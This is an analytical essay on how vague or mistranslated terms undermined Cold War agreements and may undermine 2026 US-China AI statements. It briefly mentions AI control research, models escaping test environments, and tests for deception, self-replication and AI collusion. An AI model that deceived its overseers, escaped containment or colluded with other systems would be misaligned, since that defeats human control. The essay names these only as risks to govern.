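In *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (1983), the Stanford political scientist Alexander George argued that the Basic Principles were largely a pseudo-agreement. He thought they gave the false impression that the two powers had agreed on rules for competing in the rest of the world, when they had agreed on little beyond the need to avoid nuclear war. In *Détente and Confrontation* (1985), Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who had helped negotiate SALT I, attributed the failure of détente largely to the two sides' different ideas of what it was. American leaders saw it as a way to manage the Soviet Union's rise, while Soviet leaders saw it as a way to manage America's adjustment to a world it no longer dominated. Neither side understood the other's idea well, so each saw ordinary competition as betrayal.

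One could also argue that the two governments understood each other well enough but wanted incompatible things. In that case, a precise clause on Africa would have changed nothing or, more probably, would have kept them from signing.

The political scientist Deborah Larson put more weight on distrust. In *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), she looked for missed opportunities, moments when both superpowers would have preferred an available agreement to none but suspicion kept them from reaching it. This standard is hard to meet because a historian has to show that the two sides' preferences overlapped, which suspicion alone does not prove.

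Internal records can distinguish among misreading, conflicting interests and distrust. If the cause was misreading, the two sides' officials will have recorded different expectations before the quarrel and been surprised when it came. If it was conflicting interests, the records will show that leaders knew the other side's reading and went ahead regardless, or did what they themselves condemned. If it was distrust, the records will contain evidence of an offer that one side would have accepted had it trusted the other.

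Distrust and conflicting aims both played a part on the night of 24 October 1973. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings during the war, writes in *Inside the Kremlin During the Yom Kippur War* (1995) that the leaders had no plan to send troops alone, were astonished by the American alert, and decided not to respond to it. But American intelligence had seen Soviet airborne divisions preparing to move, so Washington's fear was reasonable. Distrust explains the alert fairly well, but it does not explain why Washington turned down the joint force, because Kissinger did not want Soviet troops in Egypt on any terms.

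Angola looks mostly like a clash of interests. Brezhnev had announced his reading of the agreements in 1972, and Kissinger was running his own covert operation in Angola. That operation counts against Kissinger on the second question set out earlier, whether a government applies its reading to itself, and Egypt counts against him more. With clearer wording, the American public might not have been surprised. Nixon had presented the Moscow agreements as the start of a new era, and voters who had believed him felt cheated.

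### "A constructive relationship of strategic stability"

The phrase that Trump and Xi accepted in May 2026 has a similar history. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) describes it as a Chinese formulation that the White House "echoed". Arms controllers use "strategic stability" to mean a nuclear balance in which neither side could gain by striking first. The term would also have sounded familiar in Washington because the American government had adopted it in February, as the sociologist Junmin Wang noted in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026). Beijing uses the term to cover politics and economics too.

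Xi gave that meaning the same day. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he wanted cooperation as the mainstay, competition "within proper limits", manageable differences and a peace that people could expect to last. Foreign Minister Wang Yi added detail the next day. In the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), he began with "This is how China understands it" and ended with what he called the bottom line, that both sides must respect each other's "core interests" and abide by the three joint communiqués. The two countries built their relations on these documents of 1972, 1979 and 1982, in which Taiwan is the central difficulty.

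The White House published its own list on 17 May, which tied the phrase to "fairness and reciprocity" and dealt mostly with trade. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, found that the American list left out Taiwan, which Xi had called the most important issue between the countries. In her view, Washington wanted a calm economy, while Beijing wanted American caution.

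American officials did talk about Taiwan that week, but inconsistently. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 14 May that policy was unchanged. A day later Trump said he was holding back an arms package for the island, which he valued at $12 billion and Reuters at $14 billion, and called it "a very good negotiating chip". Wang chose his words carefully, telling reporters his "impression" was that the United States understood China's position and did not accept Taiwan's moving towards independence. Still, a Chinese official could put Trump's remark and Wang's impression together and conclude that Washington had accepted some restraint on arms sales. If an American president then approved the package, Beijing would see a broken understanding, while Washington would think it was following the policy Rubio had described.

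By September the two governments were using more similar wording but still meant different things by it. In July Wang Peng and Long Yushuai complained in Beijing Review's *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026) that Washington used "fairness" to attack Chinese industrial policy and "reciprocity" to justify matching tariffs. They listed what the Chinese reading would require of the United States, including restraint on Taiwan, technology and alliances, and acknowledged that all of it ran against current American policy. In September both governments announced a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper, counted this among five points on which the two published lists agreed completely.

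Beijing had added "respect" and kept the two American words, but Wang defined them his own way. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), a Xinhua report, he explained reciprocity as equal sovereignty without bullying, and fairness as rejecting zero-sum games and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". That last phrase is very close to the 1972 one and would be hard to apply for the same reason. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne. This is an obvious violation under Wang's definition. Bessent described it as putting "proper chip restrictions" in place and saw no conflict with the summit.

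Reinsch (2026), in *A Summit of Equals*, thinks the phrase amounts to accepting a relationship of equals, which is what Brezhnev thought he had obtained. Some Americans dismiss it, including a commentator in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan* who wrote that the Chinese excel at "word salad formulations". The danger, as with Kissinger's view of the Basic Principles, is that one side treats as rhetoric what the other will later cite as a promise.

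The Chinese government has been open about its reading since the first day, as Brezhnev was, and Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Among officials, this is therefore closer to deliberate ambiguity than to misreading. But people who see only the phrase could still misread it, including whoever drafts the action plan for the relationship. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two leaders ordered this plan in Shenzhen.

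### Ask each side for three forbidden acts

A simple test can expose different readings of a principle before either government acts on them. Each government privately lists three acts that the principle forbids, and then they compare lists. The lists must contain acts, such as "sending troops to a civil war", and not aims, such as "destabilising a region". At least one act on each list should be something that government could do itself and might want to. Otherwise both will fill their lists with things the other already does.

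We can fairly easily guess what each superpower would have listed as violations of the Basic Principles in 1972. Kissinger might have named arming an ally for a surprise attack, sending troops or proxies into a civil war, and invading a fellow communist state, as Moscow had done in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Brezhnev might have named nuclear threats, a Middle East settlement without the Soviet Union, and trade terms that depended on Soviet domestic policy. Congress imposed such terms in the winter of 1974–75, when it linked trade to freedom of emigration, and Moscow rejected them as interference in its internal affairs. The two lists do not overlap, and an afternoon spent comparing them would have shown both men that they agreed on avoiding nuclear war and very little else.

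Nobody has published such lists for "keep AI under human control", the principle that Xi put to Trump in September and again in November. We can guess from public statements how each government would treat four acts.

| Act | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system decides to launch a nuclear weapon | Forbidden, since Lima in 2024 | Forbidden, since Lima in 2024 |
| An army starts a major operation with no person involved | Forbidden, on Bessent's account | Unknown; the Shenzhen readout does not cover it |
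| A company trains a model that it could not reliably shut down | Probably allowed; Trump opposes limits on development | Probably forbidden; Xi applies the principle to development |
| A chatbot spreads political material that the state has banned | Allowed | Possibly forbidden |

The third row has the largest consequences. In Washington in September, Xi spoke of ensuring that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had just written that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as opposition to guardrails. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders talked about superintelligence there but did not discuss a definition, by Trump's account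 in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Beijing's principle therefore seems to cover the development of AI in the laboratory, while Washington's, as Bessent tells it, applies only once an army uses the product. Xi has not named anything his principle would stop a Chinese laboratory from doing, so it could prohibit less than his speeches suggest.

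The fourth row is more speculative. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China sees AI's security risks partly as risks to the Communist Party's rule. If "control" covers those risks, a Chinese official could regard an uncensored American chatbot as a failure of human control, a complaint that American negotiators would not recognise.

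When an act appears on only one list, it helps to ask the government that left it out whether it considers itself free to do so. A yes is awkward, but hearing it in a meeting is better than learning it later from a satellite photograph or a leaked document. A refusal to answer is also informative, though it may mean only that the government is keeping some military options private, which governments have good reasons to do.

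Either side can undermine the test by writing a dishonest list. Pressing leaders for examples could also prevent an agreement, since a vague principle may be all they can accept, as a precise clause on Africa might have prevented the Basic Principles. Officials can avoid most of that risk by exchanging lists in private after the leaders have announced the phrase. They could do so in the AI dialogue that both governments announced in September, which exists to exchange views on risks. If the only act on both lists were the nuclear one, the two governments would know that they had agreed to nothing beyond Lima, and neither would plan its defences on the belief that the other had promised more.

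## Fix the key words in both languages

Lists of forbidden acts help only if each side reads the other's correctly, and American and Chinese officials write theirs in different languages. An interpreter who has only a second or two to choose an equivalent word can get two people to agree to a sentence that neither would accept in the other's language. The United States and China have had one such mismatch since the 1970s, in a verb concerning Taiwan, the subject Beijing cares about most.

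### "Acknowledge", 1972 and 1979

The United States and China issued the Shanghai Communiqué in February 1972, at the end of Nixon's visit. Kissinger recalls in *White House Years* that he had taken a conventional draft to Beijing the previous October, full of things the two sides had in common, and that Premier Zhou Enlai rejected it. Zhou wanted each government to state its own views, including those the other disliked. Long passages of the communiqué therefore open, unusually for a diplomatic text, with "The U.S. side stated" or "The Chinese side stated". Because the text recorded their disagreements over Vietnam and Korea, neither government could later claim that the other had agreed with it on those subjects. The Basic Principles, which Nixon signed in Moscow three months later, contained no such separate statements.

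On Taiwan, the Chinese paragraphs call the island a province of China. In the American paragraph, the United States "acknowledges" that "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and adds that it does not challenge this. That was a fair enough account of what the two rival governments believed in 1972, since Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taipei also claimed to be the government of all China. The Chinese version uses 认识到 (renshi dao), to realise or be aware of, which is close to "acknowledges" because a government can be aware of a belief without holding it.

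The second communiqué established diplomatic relations from 1 January 1979. In English the United States again "acknowledges", this time "the Chinese position". In Chinese the verb changed to 承认 (chengren), which can mean to admit but is also the ordinary word for one government's recognition of another. The same document uses 承认 where the English has the United States "recognize" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China. An English reader sees two verbs and concludes that Washington gave recognition in one sentence and withheld it in the other, while a Chinese reader sees the same verb in both. Taken literally, even the Chinese sentence only has the United States recognising a position, but I doubt many readers parse it that way.

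Senator Jacob Javits raised the difference between the English and Chinese texts in February 1979, when the Senate was debating relations with Taiwan. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, answered that "we regard the English text as being the binding text". That settled the matter for the Senate but not for Beijing, since neither communiqué gives either language priority. American officials have held ever since that the United States takes no position on who has sovereignty over Taiwan, while China cites the communiqués as an American commitment to Beijing's one-China principle. A third communiqué, on arms sales, repeated both pairs of verbs in August 1982, when both governments already knew about the mismatch.

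Between officials this has worked as deliberate ambiguity, and the two countries might not have had diplomatic relations without it. But it misleads people who read only one version. A Chinese reader who takes 承认 at face value will reasonably think that Washington breaks its word each time it sells Taiwan weapons.

The verbs used about Taiwan are still changing. In September 2026, in the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi hoped the United States would "adhere to the correct position of opposing" Taiwan independence, which presupposes that the United States already opposed it. In November Xinhua reported Trump as saying that the United States "does not support" it, the older and weaker American formula. Xi's own remark on Taiwan that day has two English versions. In Xinhua's, he tells the Americans to "do the right thing", which is a reproach. In the Chinese Embassy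 in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he says they should "keep doing the right thing", which is close to a compliment. The Chinese verb, 坚持 (to persist in), fits the second better.

### 安全: safety and security

The same two translations also differ on AI. In Chinese, Xi called on both countries to 防范人工智能安全风险. Xinhua's English version translates this as "guard against safety risks", and the embassy's as "prevent the security risks". Both sources are official or state-run, and both translations are correct, because 安全 (anquan) can mean either safety or security. English-speaking engineers usually use "safety" when the harm is unintended and "security" when someone intends it.

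The Chinese word 安全 can mean either safety or security, so the sentence "The two sides will inform each other of AI 安全 incidents" is ambiguous. If 安全 means safety, the sentence covers a hospital system that recommends wrong doses, or a model that gets out of its test environment. If it means security, the sentence covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by a foreign spy agency. A government might readily report the first kind of incident, but it would probably not report a theft to the other government if it suspected that government of the theft.

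I am not sure that negotiators should choose between "safety" and "security." In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, who works on international security at Tsinghua University, argues that a system failure may be hard to tell from a deliberate attack, and that when distrust is high a rival may see intent where there was only a fault. Xiao proposes talks on terminology and on how each country frames risk, along with joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents of uncertain cause. In the first hours of such an incident, nobody knows whether it is a safety or a security matter, so a warning arrangement that covered only one would fail when it was most needed. The broad Chinese word suits such an arrangement better than either English one, provided both governments know they have chosen it.

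English usage is also inconsistent. Bessent's aim in May was to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which any engineer would call security. Yet Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls his plan a "safety protocol", and interprets it as a way of steering the dialogue away from direct military rivalry and towards a shared enemy. It also calls AI safety "a pressing national security concern", a phrase in which Chinese would use the same word for "safety" and "security".

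### 管控 and 控制: two kinds of control

In September, Xinhua quoted Xi as saying 要保持人类对人工智能技术的管控. The word 管控 (guankong) combines "manage" and "control." In November, he said AI should stay under human 控制 (kongzhi), which simply means "control." The official English translation is "human control" both times.

The November readout also contains 管控, but applies it to disagreements that the two governments cannot resolve for now. The embassy translated it as "managed in a constructive way". People can manage a disagreement without being able to end it, and 管控 could be read just as loosely when applied to AI. "The ministry maintained 管控 over the model" could be true if the ministry had licensed the developer, registered the model and restricted who could use it, even if nobody could have stopped the model once it began to act. "The model remained under human 控制" would normally mean that somebody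 could stop it.

That may be reading too much into two speeches, because Chinese writers often use the words interchangeably. But Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, combined both ideas in one sentence of a state radio report on the September summit. He said the two countries had a responsibility to 管控 the pace and direction of AI's development, and to ensure that this development is always 受控于人, controlled by people. He seems to treat the first as something governments do and the second as a condition they are trying to secure. An American negotiator who hears "control" for both will miss that Diao has also proposed governing how fast AI develops.

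The September sentence also lacks a subject in Chinese. The Foreign Ministry's English version, "AI must be kept under human control", doesn't specify who must keep it there either. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), however, has "the two sides should maintain human control over AI technologies". The first version states a general principle, while the second proposes a duty for the two governments. Chinese grammar permits both, so if Trump nodded, it would matter which version his interpreter had just used.

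China's defence ministry has applied the phrase "human control" to weapons. In March 2026 a reporter asked about the US Department of War's demand that American technology companies allow unrestricted use of their AI. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, replied that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). His reply makes Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting somewhat more plausible than the readouts alone do, because a Chinese leader who speaks of human control may well have weapons in mind. But the reply doesn't mention Bessent's rule about "major" operations.

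It is also unclear how much China thinks "human control" forbids. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China listed five basic characteristics of such weapons, including that nobody could terminate them once they had started and that they could learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any weapon an army would want to buy fits that description. The Americans have long resisted the phrase "human control" in the same talks. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Bessent also said "human judgment" in his New York speech before Shenzhen. A commander can exercise judgment by sending out a system that then finds its own targets. If an interpreter translated "judgment" as 控制 (control), Xi would have heard a concession that no American had made.

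Researchers have added a third sense of "control". In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a Californian laboratory, used "AI control" to mean precautions that would prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it were trying to. An engineer who joins the dialogue may well use the word in this sense, which is much narrower and easier to test than the diplomats' sense.

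### Super intelligence

Trump wanted a new name for AI because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On the day the two governments published their accounts of the September summit, reporters asked Beijing about the term the American account used for AI. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China attaches importance to the American position and respects the American choice of term. The ministry's Chinese text reads 尊重美方的提法, where 提法 means a way of putting something. The spokesperson also invited further exchanges "to seek consensus", which suggests the two governments had not yet reached one.

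That supports the guess that the White House had treated China's tolerance of its term as an agreement to share it. This reverses the case of the Taiwan verb, since here the American side made more of a polite formula than the Chinese had meant by it. Xinhua did change its wording slightly. In its September readout, even Trump says 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). Its November report has him saying 超级智能 (super intelligence), while Xi still says 人工智能.

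Translating "SI" literally would cause trouble in an agreement. Chinese researchers use 超级智能 as English speakers used "superintelligence" before September 2026, for systems far beyond human ability. Suppose both governments promise to report "SI incidents" and the Chinese text says 超级智能事件. An American official who follows the new house style will think this covers a malfunctioning customer-service bot, while a Chinese engineer will think it covers nothing until somebody builds a superintelligence, and could in good faith fail to report a serious accident. The negotiators avoided this problem in September by using 人工智能事件 ("AI incidents") in the Chinese list of outcomes. A line in the next text stating that the American term and 人工智能 mean the same thing would make that permanent.

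Two less central terms need the same care. 事件 (shijian) can be any event or incident, deliberate or not, whereas 事故 (shigu) is an accident. And in September Xi wanted both countries to prevent AI from being 滥用恶用. Both English versions have "misuse and abuse", which sounds redundant, but the Chinese distinguishes indiscriminate or improper use (滥用) from malicious use (恶用). Putting face recognition in every school corridor might be an example of the first, and cloning voices to rob pensioners is an example of the second.

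### What each country counts as a safety risk

Even a perfect translation of 安全风险 would not settle which risks the term covers. At Beijing's press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that China had always wanted a comprehensive approach to AI, including ethical rules and human control, while the United States wanted one limited to safety and to warnings between particular parties. The reporter thought the new channel resembled the American approach and asked whether China was changing its position. According to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, Guo Jiakun neither accepted nor disputed this description and replied that China favoured the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

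Published documents partly support the reporter's account. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the direction of the country's internet regulator, sorts risks into flaws in the technology itself, harms from its use, and wider effects on society. These include tampered training data, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, illegal content, lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots, and AI that escapes human control. A separate 2024 technical document sets basic 安全 requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values".

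The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is much narrower. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It deals with the most capable models and divides their risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. It proposes "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The laboratory's tests of models against the framework covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, self-replication, unsupervised AI research and collusion between AI systems.

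The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* treats "safe" and "secure" as separate qualities. It calls a system safe if the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour.

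| Risk | China's Framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | CAISI, at its renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks that use AI | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of human control over a model | Included | Included, with tests | Not among the named priorities |
| Political content that the state bans | Included | Not included | Not included |
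| Lost jobs, dependence on chatbots | Included | Not among the tests | Not included |

In the fourth row, the two governments' standards contradict each other. In September 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, counted how often they repeated Chinese government narratives, and treated this as a fault. A Chinese regulator would treat contradicting those narratives as a fault. Each government could therefore call the other's chatbots unsafe for giving answers that the other's rules reward. A shared definition will have to exclude political content explicitly, or the first complaint may well be about that content.

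The Chinese experts' list is closer to American practice than to their own government's. Under its 2025 rules for its most capable models, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and the Shanghai tests include a counterpart to each. The Shanghai researchers also kept persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its tracked categories that year. Technical experts from the two countries could probably agree on three or four risks in a week, but their agreement would not commit their ministries.

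### How negotiators conform two texts

The superpowers matched the wording of their agreements through a routine diplomats call conforming. Once the negotiators have settled the substance, linguists and lawyers from both delegations compare the two language versions clause by clause. Where a word in one has no good equivalent in the other, they look for a pair of terms that match. The comparison can also reveal that the delegations meant different things, in which case the clause goes back to the negotiators. Before an American official signs, State Department translators must certify that the two texts have the same meaning in all substantive respects.

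The two governments then sign two originals, each containing both languages. The ABM Treaty and both SALT agreements declare the English and Russian texts "equally authentic". Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the words are presumed to mean the same in each version. If they turn out not to, the reader must look for the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. Christopher could not have given the Senate the answer he did under such a clause. Conforming the texts does not prevent every dispute, and the superpowers still disagreed over what "develop" meant in the ABM Treaty.

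It also covers only the versions that somebody conforms. In September 1971 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on Berlin in English, French and Russian. It provided that the "ties" between West Berlin and West Germany would continue and develop. The agreement had no authentic German text, although the people who had to live under it spoke German. West Germany translated "ties" as *Bindungen*, which suggests political bonds, while East Germany preferred *Verbindungen*, which suggests connections such as railways. The two governments quarrelled over this within days of the signing, and for years afterwards each could use its own translation to object to the other's conduct in the city.

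The AI statements of 2026 are in a weaker position than the Berlin agreement because they have no authentic text in any language. But the two governments do not need a treaty to make their versions match. American and Chinese officials very probably shared a draft in September, and they could exchange the Chinese and English versions of any later statement a day before publishing. Two translators would have caught the mismatch between "safety" and "security" in an afternoon, and probably the sentence without a subject too.

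### What glossaries settled

Experts have sometimes tried to agree on terms before there is anything to sign. In 2008 the US National Academies and a group of Chinese arms-control scientists, who had been meeting for nearly twenty years, published an English–Chinese glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms. Its shared equivalents help interpreters a great deal and prevent many false starts in meetings.

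Even correct equivalents can differ in meaning. The usual Chinese for "deterrence" is 威慑 (weishe). *The Science of Military Strategy*, a standard Chinese military textbook, gives 威慑 two functions, to stop an opponent from doing something and to make an opponent do something. American strategists call only the first "deterrence" and call the second "compellence." An American who says "our forces are for deterrence" may therefore sound to a Chinese officer as if he were announcing coercion, even though the translation is correct.

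The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises tried definitions instead. China led the work, and they published a glossary of over two hundred terms in 2015. They agreed most easily on technical words and on words that earlier treaties had already defined. The vocabulary of nuclear doctrine, where the five differ, was much harder, and they left much of it for later. Critics thought this a thin result for several years' work. I think better of it, because a list of the words on which five governments could not agree is also useful, if they keep one.

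The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. They can find out where the two sides' experts differ without embarrassing anybody, but they cannot commit either government. Nothing in the two governments' published accounts from 2026 suggests that the official dialogue has taken up their work.

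The nuclear experience also shows that a distinction made by specialists may not reach political leaders. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese documents use 核安全 for nuclear safety and 核安保 for nuclear security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage. But when world leaders held the Nuclear Security Summits from 2010 to 2016, Beijing called them 核安全峰会, using 安全 rather than 安保.

For AI, a short glossary attached to the leaders' statements would probably help more than a long one that goes unused. A dozen words might be enough. Each entry needs cases as well as a translation, as the 威慑 example shows, and a place to record what the two sides could not agree on. The entries below are my own sketch and come from neither government.

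| Chinese and English | Covers | Does not cover | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人工智能 / AI, "SI" in American texts | Every AI system, whatever its ability | Ordinary software | Nothing, if both accept the line |
| 安全事件 / safety or security incident | A model that escapes its test environment; an attack on a third country with a stolen model | A chatbot's political opinions | Theft of a model by the other party |
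| 人类控制 / human control | A named person can stop the system while it is running | A licence or registration alone | Missile defences that must act within seconds |

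## Write down what was not agreed, and who may interpret the text

The SALT I negotiators carefully recorded the questions they could not settle. When Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement in May 1972, the two delegations attached notes to both. Some notes recorded interpretations that both sides accepted, and others recorded an interpretation that only one side held. One of the latter, on missile size, later helped convince many Americans that the Soviet Union had cheated. In 1985 the American government announced a new interpretation of the ABM Treaty, which it had been keeping for thirteen years.

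### Three kinds of note

An **agreed statement** was a joint text. Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov, who led the two delegations, initialled five for the Interim Agreement and seven for the ABM Treaty. Most clarified technical details. One limits the "potential" of certain radars, defined as power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres.

A **common understanding** was a statement by one side that the other confirmed. In the notes reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), Smith states that missile silos may not grow by more than "10-15 percent of the present dimensions", and Semenov replies that this corresponds to the Soviet understanding. Confirmations could be slow and vague. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the Americans asked on 29 January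 1972 whether the ban on mobile ABM systems ruled out any launcher or radar that was not permanently fixed. The Soviets replied on 13 April that there was "a general common understanding on this matter".

A **unilateral statement** recorded a position that the other side had not accepted. The United States failed to get a ban on mobile launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), so it announced that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Semenov announced that if America's NATO allies acquired more missile submarines, the Soviet Union could have more too. Smith replied that Washington did not accept this reasoning, and both men restated their positions on the day of the signing.

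The Vienna Convention gives these notes very different weights. It did not bind either government in 1972, since it came into force only in 1980 and the United States has never ratified it, but lawyers generally regard its rules on interpretation as customary law that binds every state. Under Article 31, a treaty's words have their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes any agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty, which covers agreed statements and, because the other side confirmed them, common understandings. A document from one party counts as context only if the others accept it as related to the treaty.

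A unilateral statement that the other side rejects is therefore, at most, a piece of negotiating history. *Treaty Interpretation* (Gardiner, 2015) contrasts Article 31, which is mandatory, with Article 32, under which a reader "may" use such supplementary material. The statement may not help the side that made it, because it proves that the negotiators raised the point and failed to agree on it. *International Law Rules on Treaty Interpretation* (Ratner) adds that these rules are not a checklist. The convention gives the text the most weight but does not rank the other evidence.

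### The missile that was not "heavy"

Article II of the Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the agreement did not define "heavy". The Soviet SS-9 was clearly heavy, and the Soviet SS-11 and the American Minuteman were clearly light. The commentary published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains the rule as a way to stop Moscow from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9. Smith's delegation worried about missiles of intermediate size. On the day of the signing, Smith stated that the United States regretted the Soviet refusal to agree on a definition and would treat as heavy any ICBM with "a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM" then in service, which was the SS-11.

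Within a year the Soviet Union was flight-testing the SS-19, which went into rebuilt SS-11 silos. It carried six warheads and was perhaps 50 percent larger than the SS-11, so it was a heavy missile by the American definition.

The limit on silos did not prevent this. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth times the square of its diameter. The negotiators had agreed to limit increases in "dimensions" without saying whether depth and diameter could both grow at once, or whether the limit was 10 percent or 15.

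| Growth in dimensions | Extra volume if only the diameter grows | Extra volume if diameter and depth both grow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.10² = 1.21, or 21 percent | 1.10³ = 1.33, or 33 percent |
| 15 percent | 1.15² = 1.32, or 32 percent | 1.15³ = 1.52, or 52 percent |

A limit of 10 or 15 percent on increases in silo dimensions could therefore allow 21 to 52 percent more volume. SALT II's 32 percent cap on increases in silo volume matches a 15 percent increase in diameter alone.

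The limit on silo size also did not restrict the size of the missile inside. A missile two metres wide in a four-metre silo could be widened to three metres without changing the silo, which would give it two and a quarter times the volume at the same length. Soviet designers made less dramatic changes, but they also made better use of the space.

Deploying the SS-19 was not a breach, because Moscow had rejected the American definition, as the American statement itself recorded. If one side could bind the other by announcing its own interpretation, Semenov's announcement about submarines would have bound Washington too. The delegations had not misread each other either, since each knew the other's position.

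People outside the talks did not know that the two sides had not agreed on a definition of a heavy missile. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that May, lists among the gains "a freeze specifically on heavy missiles (SS-9s)". That was accurate, but in June Kissinger told members of Congress that there was a safeguard against replacing light missiles with anything larger than the largest light one. He was presenting as agreed what Smith had put on record as an American view. When the SS-19 appeared, many in Congress understandably thought that Moscow had broken its word.

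The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that legalistic defences of Soviet conduct are self-defeating if they ignore the politics of the talks. It had a point. Smith ended his statement by saying that the United States was proceeding on the premise that Moscow would take its view into account. Moscow did not, and it must already have been designing the SS-19. This hard bargaining damaged trust, which hurt the Soviet Union when the Senate later debated SALT II, but the Americans had heard Moscow's refusal before they signed.

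The definition of a heavy ICBM was still unresolved in November 1975, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975). SALT II defined it as an ICBM heavier than the heaviest light ICBM in service when the treaty was signed in 1979, which was the SS-19. Moscow had accepted something like the American formula after it had deployed the missile the formula was meant to stop. Carter and Brezhnev also signed the agreed statements and common understandings to SALT II themselves, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, whereas in 1972 the heads of delegation had only initialled the agreed statements.

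### Washington rereads the ABM Treaty

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to find ways of destroying Soviet missiles in flight, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. The ABM Treaty stood in the way. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons. According to *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour 1989), the statement surprised even Secretary of State George Shultz.

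The legal case came from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, and it depended on three passages:

- Article II defines an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- Article V forbids each side to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
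- Agreed Statement D provides that if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" are "created in the future", the parties will discuss and agree specific limits on them.

Sofaer took the list in Article II to be complete. On that reading, Article V did not apply to a laser in orbit, because a laser is not an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar. Only Agreed Statement D covered lasers, and it restricted their deployment but not their development or testing. He also argued that Statement D would have been redundant if the treaty already covered lasers, because Article III banned every deployment that it did not expressly permit. He said the secret American record of the talks showed that Soviet negotiators had refused to limit future technology.

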